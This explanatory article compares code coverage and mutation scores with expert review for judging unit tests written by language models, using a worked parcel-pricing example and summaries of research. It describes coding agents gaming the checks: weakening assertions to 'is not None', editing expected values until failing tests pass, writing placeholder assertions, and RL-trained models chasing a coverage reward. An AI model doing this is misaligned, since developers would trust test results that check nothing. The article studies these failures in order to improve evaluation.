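# Automated coverage metrics and expert review in judging AI-generated test code

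## Two ways of judging a test suite

Automated tests are small pieces of code that run parts of a program and compare the results with what its developers intended. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many of these tests. One way to judge the quality of the tests is to measure code coverage, the share of the program that runs during testing. Another is to have experienced engineers read and score them. The two methods can give very different results, since a test suite may call nearly every method of a program and still get poor marks from the engineers.

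### What a unit test is and what it is for

A unit test checks the smallest part of a program that can run on its own. Depending on the language, that part is a function, a method (a function that belongs to a class) or a whole class (a bundle of data together with the methods that work on it). Fontes, Gay and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation*, teach the technique on a small Python class that works out a person's body mass index and assigns a weight category. A test for it, adapted from one of theirs, takes three lines:

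```
person = BMICalc(height=160, weight=65, age=21)
category = person.classify_bmi_adults()
assert category == "Overweight"
```

The first line describes a 21-year-old who is 160 centimetres tall and weighs 65 kilograms. The second line calls the code under test. The third is the assertion, which compares the code's result with the one the tester expected. The index here is 65 divided by 1.6 squared, about 25.4, and the adult category "Overweight" runs from 25 up to 30, so the test passes. If a programmer later mistyped the 25 as 35, the method would return "Normal weight" and the test would fail.

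A test oracle is whatever determines the correct outcome for a test. In this example the oracle is the word "Overweight", which a tester can get by looking it up in the published table of thresholds or by running the method and copying its output. Both approaches produce the same three lines today, but only the first could have exposed a mistake that was already in the code.

This is a happy-path test, which uses ordinary input and expects no errors. A fuller test suite would also pass a 12-year-old to the adult method and check that it raises an error. Testing larger programs takes more setup. A fixture is the prepared state a test starts from, such as a ready-made object or a database with sample records. A mock stands in for something the code under test depends on, such as a payment service, and returns answers the tester has scripted. A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others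 even though the code has not changed.

Developers want three things from tests. The most obvious is to find bugs that are in the code now. Another is to catch bugs that somebody introduces later, because a suite can run again after every change. Bender reports in *Testing Overview*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, that the team behind the company's search server once found bugs that affected users in more than 80% of its releases. The team then required tests with every change, and within a year emergency releases had halved. This is a before-and-after account from one company, and other things may have changed that year, but it explains why engineers care so much about catching later bugs. The third purpose is documentation. A reader can learn how a method that checks whether someone is an adult treats a 12-year-old by finding the test of that case, provided the test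 is clear enough to read.

A test can serve one of these purposes but not another. For example, a test whose expected value comes from the code's own output cannot reveal an existing bug but will still flag a later change.

### How a language model writes a suite

A chatbot can write a test from a pasted function, while a coding agent is a language model with tools that also let it open files, edit them and run commands. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes such agents as working on a task in a loop, calling build systems and test frameworks until they treat the task as complete.

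The agent first reads the code under test and the files around it. It needs the surrounding files because a test that uses a class has to construct an object of that class correctly, often with several other objects inside. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a review of 178 publications, finds that many tests fail to build because this kind of project information is missing. The agent also reads existing tests to match their style, framework and assertion patterns, according to Anthropic's *Common workflows*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code.

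Next the agent writes the tests and runs them. Some fail to build, some crash, and some fail an assertion. The model receives the error messages, edits the tests and runs them again. *GitHub Copilot Testing for .NET Brings AI-powered Unit Tests to Visual Studio* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a commercial product that uses the same loop and repeats it until the result is stable.

The repair step can hide bugs. When an assertion fails, either the test or the program is wrong, and the failure message does not show which. An agent that edits the expected value until the test passes may have corrected its own mistake, or it may have recorded a real bug as correct behaviour. Discarding the failing tests is no safer because, as Chu and colleagues point out, the tests that fail on the current code may be the ones that expose its defects.

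The coverage number that people use to judge a test suite is often the one the agent was working towards when it wrote the tests. Anthropic's suggested prompts first ask the agent to find functions that no test covers, then to write tests, add edge cases, and finally run the tests and fix failures. Microsoft's product reports coverage before and after, and a user can ask it for a target such as 80%. Coverage targets influence people too. Bender observes that when teams set a minimum of 80%, engineers come to treat it as a maximum and submit changes with that much coverage and no more.

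The other reason automatic measures appeal is the volume of AI-generated tests. A model can produce a syntactically valid test file within seconds (*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, 2026). In the repositories behind *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of coding agents' commits (saved sets of changes) added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) counts 179,732 AI-generated test files in AIDev, a single database of code changes from real projects.

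In *VibeCheck* (Tabassum, Intesum and colleagues, 2026), AI coding tools wrote tests for 15 student projects, and one tool produced 382 test cases for a single project. At two minutes per test, a reviewer would need almost thirteen hours to read them, while a coverage tool needs only the time it takes to run them. Human review capacity has not grown nearly as fast as the volume of generated code, and *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) identifies this gap as a new bottleneck in software development.

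### What the tool records and what the expert reads

Coverage.py, a coverage tool for Python, logs every line that executes while the tests run, analyses the program to find all the lines that could have executed, and reports the difference. Other tools count larger or smaller units. Method coverage, the share of methods in which at least some code ran, is among the coarsest measures. *Coverage Counters*, the reference page for the Java tool JaCoCo, treats a method as executed once a single instruction inside it has run, and OpenClover's *Method coverage* defines the measure by whether execution entered the method. Stricter automatic measures include the mutation score, the share of small artificial faults planted in the code that make at least one test fail.

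A coverage report takes almost no effort to produce, two people who run the same stable suite get the same figure, and it points to code that no test has touched. But it records only which code the tests run. The three-line test above runs the constructor, the method that computes the index and the method that classifies adults. Without its assertion, the test would still run the same methods, and the coverage report would not change.

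An expert reviewer judges a test suite by reading its code. Bender wants a person to check tests because nobody writes tests for them. In a formal evaluation, the reviewer scores each suite against a rubric, a written list of quality dimensions with a scale for each. Rubrics differ, but correctness, structure and maintainability cover most of what engineers look for.

*Correctness* is the extent to which a test runs, has an oracle that agrees with what the code is supposed to do, and has assertions strong enough to fail if the code does something else. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a test that passes but does badly on this measure. A function must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. If the implementation wrongly reorders the original too, a model that derives its test from that implementation may assert that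 the original has changed. That test can run, pass and reach every line, and it would start to fail only once someone fixed the bug.

*Structure* covers whether a reader can tell set-up, call and assertion apart, whether each test checks one behaviour, and whether the tests can run in any order without affecting one another. Google's guidance on unit testing describes a method that displays a purchase message and adds a warning if the customer's balance is low. A single test that checks both messages would score poorly on structure, because it grows as the method gains behaviours, and whoever investigates a failure must first work out which behaviour broke. Google advises writing one test per behaviour. One test per method is more tempting for anyone aiming for method coverage, because it is enough to reach 100%.

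*Maintainability* is the effort a test will demand from developers for as long as they keep it. Under Google's guidance, engineers should not need to think about a test again until it fails, and a failure should mean a real bug with a clear cause. Its example of a poor test is for a program that stores payments in a database. The test calls an internal method directly and checks that the stored record is exactly "me,you,100". Engineers call such a test brittle because renaming the method or changing the storage format would break it, even though users would notice no difference.

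Structure and maintainability overlap, since a badly arranged test is usually hard to maintain, and every rubric divides them differently. Tabassum and colleagues score five dimensions: whether tests run, the strength of their assertions, edge cases, isolation, and maintainability, which includes organisation. "Maintainability" scores from two evaluations can therefore measure rather different things.

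### The puzzle and three explanations

A hypothetical case from Tabassum and colleagues compares the two methods. A developer asks an AI tool for tests of a new login component. The suite compiles, passes and has high coverage, but most assertions check only that a method returned a non-empty value. No test tries a wrong password or an expired session. The tests share fixtures that any of them can alter, and the set-up code is repeated in near-identical copies. An engineer would mark this suite down on all three dimensions, and the coverage figure would not show these problems.

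The puzzle is how near-complete method coverage and low expert ratings can go together, and it has three candidate explanations.

The simplest explanation is that coverage and the engineers' scores measure different things. Coverage measures how much of a program the tests run, while the engineers' scores reflect how well the tests check that code and how easy they will be to maintain. Both could then be right, in which case the engineers' complaints should be about problems that an execution log doesn't show, such as weak assertions, obscure names or duplicated set-up. An evaluation would then need to report both results, because neither can replace the other.

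Coverage may also be a poor measure of how well tests find faults. Fontes and colleagues explain that developers cannot know in advance which faults a program contains, so they use the amount of code exercised to approximate how effective the tests are. If suites with higher coverage turned out to find few additional bugs, coverage would be a poor approximation regardless of what reviewers thought of the code. The remedy would then be a better automatic measure, which might agree with the engineers more often.

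Expert reviewers may be unreliable. Two competent engineers can disagree over whether a shared fixture is tidy or dangerous, and some may mark down an unfamiliar style that does no harm. Researchers check for this by measuring inter-rater agreement, the extent to which independent reviewers give the same tests the same scores. If agreement is low, a poor rating would reflect the reviewer as much as the suite. High agreement would be more reassuring, but reviewers with similar training can share a bias. Ratings are more trustworthy if they also match independent measures, such as bugs missed or hours spent on repairs.

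All three explanations predict a weak correlation between coverage and expert ratings, so observing that correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires separate evidence on whether coverage is associated with finding real bugs, and on whether reviewers agree with one another and their ratings match what later happens to the tests. The answer may also depend on which aspect of the tests is being judged. For example, engineers could agree almost unanimously that an expected value is wrong but disagree about how to arrange the set-up code.

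## Why full method coverage proves so little

It doesn't take an experiment to tell whether coverage and an engineer's score measure different things, because the answer depends on how coverage is defined. The small class below, which prices parcels for a courier and chooses a sticker for each one, shows this.

```
class Parcel:
    def fee(self, weight, express):
        if weight <= 0:
            raise ValueError("weight must be positive")
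        base = 5 if weight <= 10 else 9
        if express:
            base = base * 2
        return base

    def label(self, weight):
        return "heavy" if weight > 10 else "light"
```

A parcel costs 5 up to weight 10 and 9 above it. Express delivery doubles the price, and a weight of zero or less raises an error. Suppose a coding agent writes two tests for the class:

```
def test_fee():
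    assert Parcel().fee(3, False) is not None

def test_label():
    assert Parcel().label(3) is not None
```

Both pass. A Python method returns `None`, the language's null value, when it has nothing else to return, so each test checks only that the method returned something.

### What each measure counts

Every measure here is a fraction.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | The two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
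| Method coverage | methods in which at least one instruction ran | all methods | 2/2 |
| Line coverage | executable lines that ran | all executable lines | 5/7 |
| Branch coverage | decision outcomes (true or false) that occurred | all decision outcomes | 4/8 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | conditions that the tests showed to change a decision on their own | all conditions | 0/4 |
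| Mutation score | planted faults that make a test fail | all planted faults that change behaviour | 0/4 |

The two methods together have seven lines. `fee(3, False)` skips the line that raises the error and the line that doubles the price, so five run. Each of the code's four decisions has two possible outcomes, and the tests produce only one of them.

Method coverage is full because it requires very little. JaCoCo counts a method as covered once a single instruction in it has run, and an instruction is one step of compiled Java code, smaller than a line. If the agent had called `fee(0, False)` instead and expected an error, the test would never have calculated a price. Method coverage would still be 2/2, but line coverage would drop to 3/7 and branch coverage to 2/8. JaCoCo also counts constructors as methods, including those the compiler adds, so it would report 3/3 for a Java version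 of this class.

Tools also count branches differently. According to coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement*, the tool records jumps between lines, so it does not count the choices inside the two one-line conditionals. It would find four branches in `Parcel` and report two as taken. JaCoCo analyzes compiled code, where a one-line conditional is a branch like any other, and would find eight. With branch measurement on, coverage.py also combines lines and branches into one percentage. It includes the `class` and `def` lines, which run as soon as Python loads the file, and the two tests score 10/14, or 71%.

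### Which measures imply which

If the tests enter every method and take every decision both ways, they run every reachable line, and if they run every line, they run some part of every method. The reverse implications don't hold. For example, the two tests reach full method coverage but never run two of the lines.

MC/DC is stricter than branch coverage only where a decision combines several conditions. Suppose the courier also charged double for fragile parcels, so that the code read `if express or fragile`. Testing one express parcel and one ordinary parcel would take the decision both ways and satisfy branch coverage, but both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten `fragile`. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which here means adding a third test with a parcel that is fragile but not express.

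Method coverage is weaker than statement coverage, which Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) regard as a minimal requirement at best in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for NASA. The aviation standard of the time did not ask for method coverage. It required modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical software, decision coverage for the next level down and statement coverage for the level below that. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n inputs, while trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. For 36 inputs, the MC/DC minimum is 37 tests, while trying every combination would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second.

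In practice, full branch coverage may not mean that every method was called, because of how tools define their terms. JaCoCo counts branches only in `if` and `switch` statements and ignores exception handling. A method without these statements has no branches, so a class can show 100% branch coverage even if no test calls that method.

### Planting faults

Mutation testing checks whether tests fail when the code is wrong. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if all the tests pass. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) excludes from the mutation score "equivalent" mutants, whose changes make no difference to the program's behaviour.

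Here are four mutants of `Parcel`:

- The base price of 5 becomes 6.
- The line that doubles the price disappears.
- "Heavy" and "light" swap places.
- `weight <= 10` becomes `weight < 10`, so a parcel of exactly 10 costs 9.

All four survive the agent's tests, because a wrong price or a wrong label is still not null. If the agent asserts the exact values 5 and "light" instead, coverage stays the same because the calls are the same, but the tests kill the changed base price and the swapped labels. The other two survive because neither test sends an express parcel or one that weighs exactly 10.

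| Suite | Method | Line | Branch | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two calls, results only "not null" | 2/2 | 5/7 | 4/8 | 0/4 |
| Two calls, exact values | 2/2 | 5/7 | 4/8 | 2/4 |
| Two calls, exact values, plus `fee(10, True) == 10` | 2/2 | 6/7 | 5/8 | 4/4 |
| Five calls that take every branch, results only "not null" | 2/2 | 7/7 | 8/8 | 0/4 |
| Five calls that take every branch, exact values | 2/2 | 7/7 | 8/8 | 3/4 |

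The five calls are `fee(3, False)`, `fee(12, True)`, `label(3)`, `label(12)` and `fee(0, False)`, the last of which the test expects to raise an error. With weak assertions, these calls reach full coverage on every measure up to branch coverage but kill no mutants.

The suite that kills all four mutants never runs the line that raises the error, because none of the four faults is on that line. A mutation score therefore depends on which faults the tool plants. Hamidi and colleagues note that mutation testing subsumes the structural criteria, but this holds only if the set of mutants is rich enough. One way to get such a set is to plant two mutants for each condition, one that makes it always true and one that makes it always false, as *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does. Only a test in which the condition is false can kill the "always true" mutant, so a suite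 that kills both mutants must have taken both branches.

Mutation scores also depend on which mutants are counted. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) report a raw score, which divides by all the mutants of a method, and a normalised score, which divides only by mutants in code the suite ran. The two tests with exact values score 2/4 raw and 2/3 normalised, because neither runs the doubling line.

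Mutation testing has a more basic limit: it treats the current code as correct. As Zhao and colleagues point out, it requires a test suite that passes, which excludes tests that expose an existing bug. If the programmer had typed 6 instead of the 5 in the price list and the agent had asserted 6, that assertion would get full credit for killing a mutant that changed the 6 to 7. The method is also slow because the tests have to run again for each mutant. *Real world mutation testing*, the home page of the Java mutation tool PIT, recommends running it only on code that has just changed.

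### What a reviewer would write

An engineer who read the agent's original two tests would probably have no complaint about their structure, since each one is short and calls one method. But the engineer would criticize them harshly on correctness, because they pass even if the fee is −1 and neither tests the price list. The engineer would then list the missing cases, which are express delivery, a heavy parcel, a parcel of exactly 10 and a weight of zero.

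The version with exact values would earn a better mark. Its tests are correct, but they check only a light standard parcel, so it would still miss the same cases. A coverage report cannot distinguish the two suites at any level in the table.

The five-call suite with weak assertions has perfect coverage but should score hardly better on correctness than the original two tests. A reviewer might even call it worse, because five passing tests with names like `test_fee_heavy_express` would lead a colleague to believe that somebody had checked the price of a heavy express parcel.

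### How generated suites get there

An agent that writes tests for existing code can end up with such a suite in several ways, which roughly follow the order of its work.

*The expected values come from the code.* An agent can get the expected price by running `fee(3, False)`, the same shortcut as copying the category in the body mass index example. Human testers also naturally tend to do this when they start from source code, according to guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues reprint. The guidance adds that such tests cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented.

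Hamidi and colleagues measured how many faults tests find when language models write both the program and the tests. They counted a fault as triggered when a test ran an input on which the faulty program behaves differently from a correct one, and as detected only when an assertion also failed. Suites that had reached the highest available statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults on average and detected 1–2%. The researchers had kept only the hardest fault for each task, which lowers both figures but does not explain the gap between them. When they hid the faulty code and gave the model only the task description, detection improved by about 6.6% on average, so copying from the code is probably not the only reason for the wrong expected results in the assertions.

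*Mocks replace the real behaviour.* Suppose `Parcel` had a third method, `total`, that adds up the fees for a list of weights. A test could replace `fee` with a mock that always returns 5 and check that `total([3, 0])` is 10. The test would pass and `total` would count as covered, but the same call raises an error with the real `fee`, because one parcel weighs nothing. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. The study did not judge whether individual mocks were reasonable, and some can be. But a test with a mock is reliable only to the extent that the mock behaves like the real code, and a mock that was accurate when written can become inaccurate as the real code changes.

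Some generated files even replace the code under test. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that all the techniques it evaluated produced content beyond the tests, and some of this content overrode existing functionality. A test that runs against such a replacement does not check the original code.

Weak assertions are safe for an agent whose task is to finish with passing tests. `is not None` passes for almost any implementation, so the agent seldom has to repair it, while an exact value can be wrong and need another attempt. In the extreme case, a test checks nothing, as when Shi and colleagues evaluated a test-generation tool called Panta and found that 1,073 of its 3,580 outputs were placeholders that asserted only that true is true.

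In a January 2026 post on his ploeh blog, the programmer Mark Seemann traces the problem to tests that nobody has seen fail. Developers who write a test before the code see it fail first, which shows that it can fail. Tests generated for existing code skip this step, and a reviewer can easily overlook an assertion that is always true. Seemann suggests breaking the code on purpose, watching the test fail and then restoring the code, which is mutation testing by hand.

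Failing tests still count toward method coverage. If the agent had asserted that `label(3)` is "heavy", the test would have failed, but the coverage tool would still have recorded that `label` ran. Of the 14,320 generated tests in the study by Shi and colleagues, 623 failed because their expected results did not match what the reference code did. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* found that only 56% to 59% of tests from plain prompting passed. When a run includes failing tests, much of its coverage may come from tests that no developer would keep.

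Near-duplicate tests can make a long suite look thorough. Tests of `fee(3, False)`, `fee(4, False)` and `fee(7, False)` all follow one path. The extra tests neither raise nor lower coverage, so the report doesn't show that they are redundant. *MIST-RL* (2026) had a model write 20 tests for each programming problem in a set. The best quarter of the tests, usually the first five, accounted for more than 85% of the mutation score, and about 60% of the later assertions targeted logic that earlier tests had already checked completely.

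*Coverage becomes the target.* *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes CoverUp, a Python tool that repeatedly feeds coverage gaps back to the model. Such a loop could start with the original two tests for `Parcel` and find that two lines never ran. The model then adds one test that expects an error for weight zero and another that sends a heavy express parcel and checks that the result is not null. A call to `label(12)` takes the last branch. Coverage is now complete, so the loop stops, but all four mutants are still alive.

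Coverage filters can also reject good tests. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), Meta's TestGen-LLM accepts a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. Most candidates fail at least one of these conditions, so the filter does remove many bad tests. But applied to `Parcel` with the original two tests in place, it would reject `fee(3, False) == 5`, which runs no new code, and `fee(10, False) == 5`, the simplest test that catches the mistake at exactly 10.

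Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, can create the same pressure. *CVeDRL* (2026) describes a model whose reward rose in proportion to coverage. The model came to favour happy-path tests and overlook boundary conditions, which the researchers blamed on the weak incentive to improve coverage that was already high. They replaced the linear reward with (e^(αc) − 1)/(e^α − 1), where c is coverage and α sets how sharply the curve bends. With α at 3, the last tenth of coverage earns 27% of the reward instead of 10%. The model then put more effort into code that is hard to reach. But this part of the reward depends only on what the tests run, so checking only that a result `is not None` earns as much of it as checking for an exact value.

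*Ockhamareto* (2026) gives coverage no weight, on the grounds that rewarding it encourages assertions of this kind. Its reward is 0.2 times the share of tests that pass on the reference code plus 0.8 times the mutation score. By that formula, the original two tests for `Parcel` earn 0.2, and so does the five-call suite with full branch coverage and weak assertions. The two tests with exact values earn 0.6.

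### What coverage is good for

A low figure is much more informative than a high one. If no test runs a line, no test can check it or kill a mutant on it. The agent's original calls never run the doubling line, so they can kill at most three of the four mutants, whatever they assert. According to PIT's home page, coverage can only identify code that is "definitely not tested". PIT's makers are promoting a rival measure, but the logic holds. The coverage report on `Parcel` points to the express price and the zero-weight error, two of the four cases on the reviewer's list.

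Aviation engineers use coverage in this way. As Hayhurst and colleagues describe it, they first write tests from the requirements and only then measure which code those tests ran. If some code did not run, they look for the reason and, if a test is missing, write it from the requirements too. They also count code as "exercised" only if somebody has compared its behaviour with the requirement as well as run it. For `Parcel`, such an engineer would see that the doubling line never ran, look up the express price and assert that `fee(3, True)` is 10. A coding agent in a coverage loop sees the same gap but may well take the expected fee from the code.

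In a ploeh blog post of February 2026, Seemann argues for expecting higher coverage now that models write the tests. He accepts the old view that coverage is useless as a target because it is easy to game. When people game it, they leave poor tests that somebody has to maintain, and they use up time they could have spent on something better. Generated tests take little time to write, so the wasted time matters much less. Seemann therefore treats high coverage as a minimum bar for generated tests and is unimpressed by a model that reaches only 30%, but he says that coverage is not much of a measure of quality.

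The argument is sound, but the maintenance burden remains, as Seemann acknowledges. If the agent's instructions include the minimum, it becomes a target again, and the agent can meet it with weak assertions. The effect of a minimum also depends on the code. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* compared four prompts across ten model configurations on 100 classes. Among the suites that ran, coverage was at or near its ceiling for every combination, so a minimum of 80% would have rejected few of them. A minimum is likely to have more effect in large projects, where code that depends on databases or outside services is harder to cover.

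## Do coverage and mutation scores predict the bugs found?

The `Parcel` suites show that tests can reach full coverage with useless assertions, but because they are constructed examples, they don't show how often this happens. Developers or models that run more of the code may usually check it more carefully too, in which case coverage would still be a decent guide to bug finding. To find out, researchers measure the coverage of many suites and the faults each one finds, then calculate how strongly the two are correlated.

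The usual statistic is Pearson's r, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they show no linear trend and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. Kendall's τ uses only the rankings. It is the share of pairs of test suites in which the suite with higher coverage also finds more faults, minus the share in which it finds fewer. Several of these researchers call a correlation below 0.4 weak, one from 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and anything higher strong.

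### The problem of suite size

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five large Java programs and the tests their developers had written. They randomly selected from these tests to build 31,000 smaller suites of fixed sizes, from 3 tests up to 3,000 where a program had enough. They then measured each suite's coverage and how many mutants it killed.

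Across test suites of all sizes, coverage and mutation score mostly rose together. For the date library Joda Time, the correlation (τ) was between 0.80 and 0.85, but it fell to about zero when Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size. A suite of 1,000 tests runs more code and kills more mutants than a suite of 10, so the two measures correlate across sizes even if, among suites of 1,000, those with higher coverage kill no more mutants than the rest.

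Results for the other programs were mixed. For Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft documents, the correlation was 0.94 before adjusting for suite size and between 0.46 and 0.85 at fixed sizes, which is still useful. For the database HSQLDB, suites with higher coverage killed a smaller share of the mutants they reached, even before adjusting for size. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested code but is a bad target. They thought mutation score might be a good substitute.

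They used mutants as their measure, though, and mutants are not real bugs. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, 2014) reported a significant correlation between mutation score and the detection of 357 real faults, but did not hold suite size constant. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) held it constant in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* For about 300 real faults in Java and C programs, they pooled the developers' tests with tests from automatic tools that predate language models, and drew thousands of suites from each pool. When suites of different sizes were analyzed together, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, most were roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

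Mutation scores were still useful for picking good suites. Papadakis and colleagues ranked suites of equal size by mutation score and compared the top tenth with all suites of that size. The top tenth were significantly more likely to detect the fault for 138 of the 231 Java faults, by an average of 11%, and for 59 of the 68 C faults, by an average of 46%. A correlation measures the trend over the whole range of scores, so it can be weak even if the best suites are clearly better.

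Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which criticises the practice of fixing suite size. The paper points out that developers write tests to exercise a feature or reproduce a bug, not to reach a set number. Size and coverage are also so closely linked that holding size constant removes much of the variation in coverage, which weakens the correlation between coverage and bug detection.

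Their second objection is about arithmetic. For a single bug, the outcome is yes or no: a suite detects it or does not. A correlation between a yes/no outcome and a normally distributed score cannot reach 1. Its maximum is

r_max = e^(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where p is the share of suites that detect the bug and z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p above it. The maximum is 0.80 when half the suites detect the bug and 0.58 when nine in ten do. One bug in the Closure JavaScript compiler has a pool of 6,068 tests, 23 of which expose it. A random tenth of that pool misses all 23 only about 9% of the time (0.9 to the power of 23), so 91% of such suites detect the bug and the correlation cannot exceed 0.56. With larger suites, nearly every one detects it, and the correlation drops towards zero however good the mutation score is as a measure.

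The objection is strong. People don't write tests by mixing suites of different sizes or by randomly drawing suites of a fixed size. Mixing sizes makes coverage and mutation scores look like better predictors of the bugs found than they are, while fixing the size of randomly drawn suites can make them look worse.

### Three views of generated suites

A language model writes a whole test suite for a given piece of code, so researchers don't have to draw tests from a pool. Zhao and colleagues repeated both analyses on suites generated this way. They selected 318 methods that had contained a bug, from 17 projects in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects that stores the code before and after the developers' fix. Eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, wrote tests for every method. Two of the models ran both with and without a separate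 reasoning stage, which makes 13 settings. Each setting wrote one suite from the fixed version of each method and another from the buggy version, for a total of 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests.

A suite detected a bug if at least one of its tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. In the main analysis, the model was given only the fixed version. This imitates regression testing, in which tests written for correct code should catch bugs introduced later.

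Zhao and colleagues calculated each correlation three ways. For the pooled view, they drew 100 methods at random, each with a suite that one of the models had written for it. They calculated the average coverage of those suites and the share of bugs they detected, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. The within-model view uses the same procedure on the suites of a single model setting. The between-model view has only 13 points, one for each setting, made up of its average coverage over all its suites and the share of bugs it detected.

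The table gives the correlations with real-bug detection when every method counts equally. Modified condition coverage is a close relative of MC/DC.

| Measure | Pooled | Within one model | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.368 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.617 |
| Branch coverage | 0.385 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.861 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.379 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.573 |
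| Mutation score, raw | 0.475 | below 0.4 | 0.863 |
| Mutation score, normalised | 0.511 | below 0.4 | 0.493 (not significant) |

Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit on the other accounts for. Between models, branch coverage accounts for about 74% of the variation in bugs detected, but within a model, coverage usually accounts for less than 4%.

The 0.861 correlation is the highest of the six between-model coefficients for coverage, and it rests on only 13 points, four of which come from two models run twice. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.96. The correlation also depends on how the researchers average. If they instead add up the branches of all methods, so that a few long methods dominate, it falls to 0.542 and just misses statistical significance.

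Suite size did not explain the result. When every suite was cut to 10 or 5 randomly chosen tests, the between-model correlation for branch coverage stayed at about 0.86, and with only 3 tests it fell to 0.68. The number of tests also had almost no correlation with mutation score in the pooled view. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference from the older studies to how the suites were created. When a model writes 15 tests for one method and 6 for another, the first method probably has more to test. By contrast, when tests are drawn at random from a project's whole test pool, each extra test is likely to reach a new part of the program.

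### How a metric can rank models but not suites

The same measure can be informative about models and almost useless for a single suite. Suppose two models each write one test suite for each of 100 bugs. Model A's suites average 90% branch coverage and detect 60 bugs, while model B's average 80% and detect 46, so branch coverage ranks the models correctly. Suppose also that the 50 suites from A with the highest coverage detect 30 bugs and the other 50 also detect 30, and that B's halves detect 23 each. Coverage then doesn't help an engineer predict whether one suite from A will detect its bug, because the chance is 60% in either half.

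The real data are less extreme, but the pattern is the same. Within one model, much of the difference in coverage probably comes from the methods. A short method with one condition is easier to cover than a long one with nested conditions, but this doesn't determine how subtle the bug is or whether the assertion would catch it. Every model was given the same 318 methods, so these differences largely cancel out when each model's results are averaged.

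Averaging over random groups of 100 suites reduces the variation in coverage and detection to the same degree, so the expected correlation is the same as for individual suites.

The models also differ in general ability. A stronger model is likely to think of more cases, which raises coverage, and to write better assertions, which catch more bugs. Coverage would then rank models well without being the reason they find more bugs. Every model in the experiment got the same plain request for unit tests, with no coverage feedback. If a developer has a model revise its tests repeatedly to raise coverage, as in the loop that completed `Parcel`'s coverage without killing a mutant, its average coverage can rise while its assertions stay the same. Coverage might then no longer rank models well.

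Average branch coverage over a few hundred methods can therefore help a team choose between models, as long as the code is correct and no model has had coverage as its target, but branch coverage is little help to a reviewer deciding whether to accept a single suite.

### When the code already contains the bug

Everything in the table depends on the model having seen correct code. In ordinary development nobody can be sure of that.

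Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bug in `StringUtils.equals`, a method from the Java library Apache Commons Lang that checks whether two pieces of text have the same content. Java has several types for text, including `String` and `StringBuilder`, so the method should return true for a `String` and a `StringBuilder` that both contain "abc". The fixed version compares the characters and returns true. The buggy version calls `String`'s `equals` method, which returns true only if the other value is also a `String`, so it returns false for this pair.

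The researchers gave the same model each version with the same prompt. These are the assertions it wrote:

```
// after reading the fixed version
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));

// after reading the buggy version
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

Both tests make the same call. Given the buggy code, the model found the input that triggers the bug but recorded the wrong answer as the expected one. Like the list-sorting test from Liang and colleagues, this test passes, counts towards coverage and will fail only when somebody fixes the method. An engineer who knows what the method is for would reject the assertion at once.

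Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with suites the models wrote from buggy code. The correlation between coverage and bug detection was weak in all three views, including the between-model view. Mutation scores can't replace coverage here, because mutation testing requires a suite that passes on the current code.

Most evaluations have not addressed this problem. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier studies of test generation, all of which gave the model the code under test. Only four measured the detection of real bugs, and only one considered that the code might be wrong. But a coding agent faces this problem when it writes tests for a feature it has just written, because its own mistakes are in the code it reads.

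The replication covers only Java and one way of prompting, with models that are now at least a year old. The prompt contained the method and its surroundings but no separate specification, and Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that documentation helps a model work out the intended behaviour. With a good specification, coverage of buggy code might be more informative, though nobody has tested that here.

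### Why a ceiling lowers a correlation

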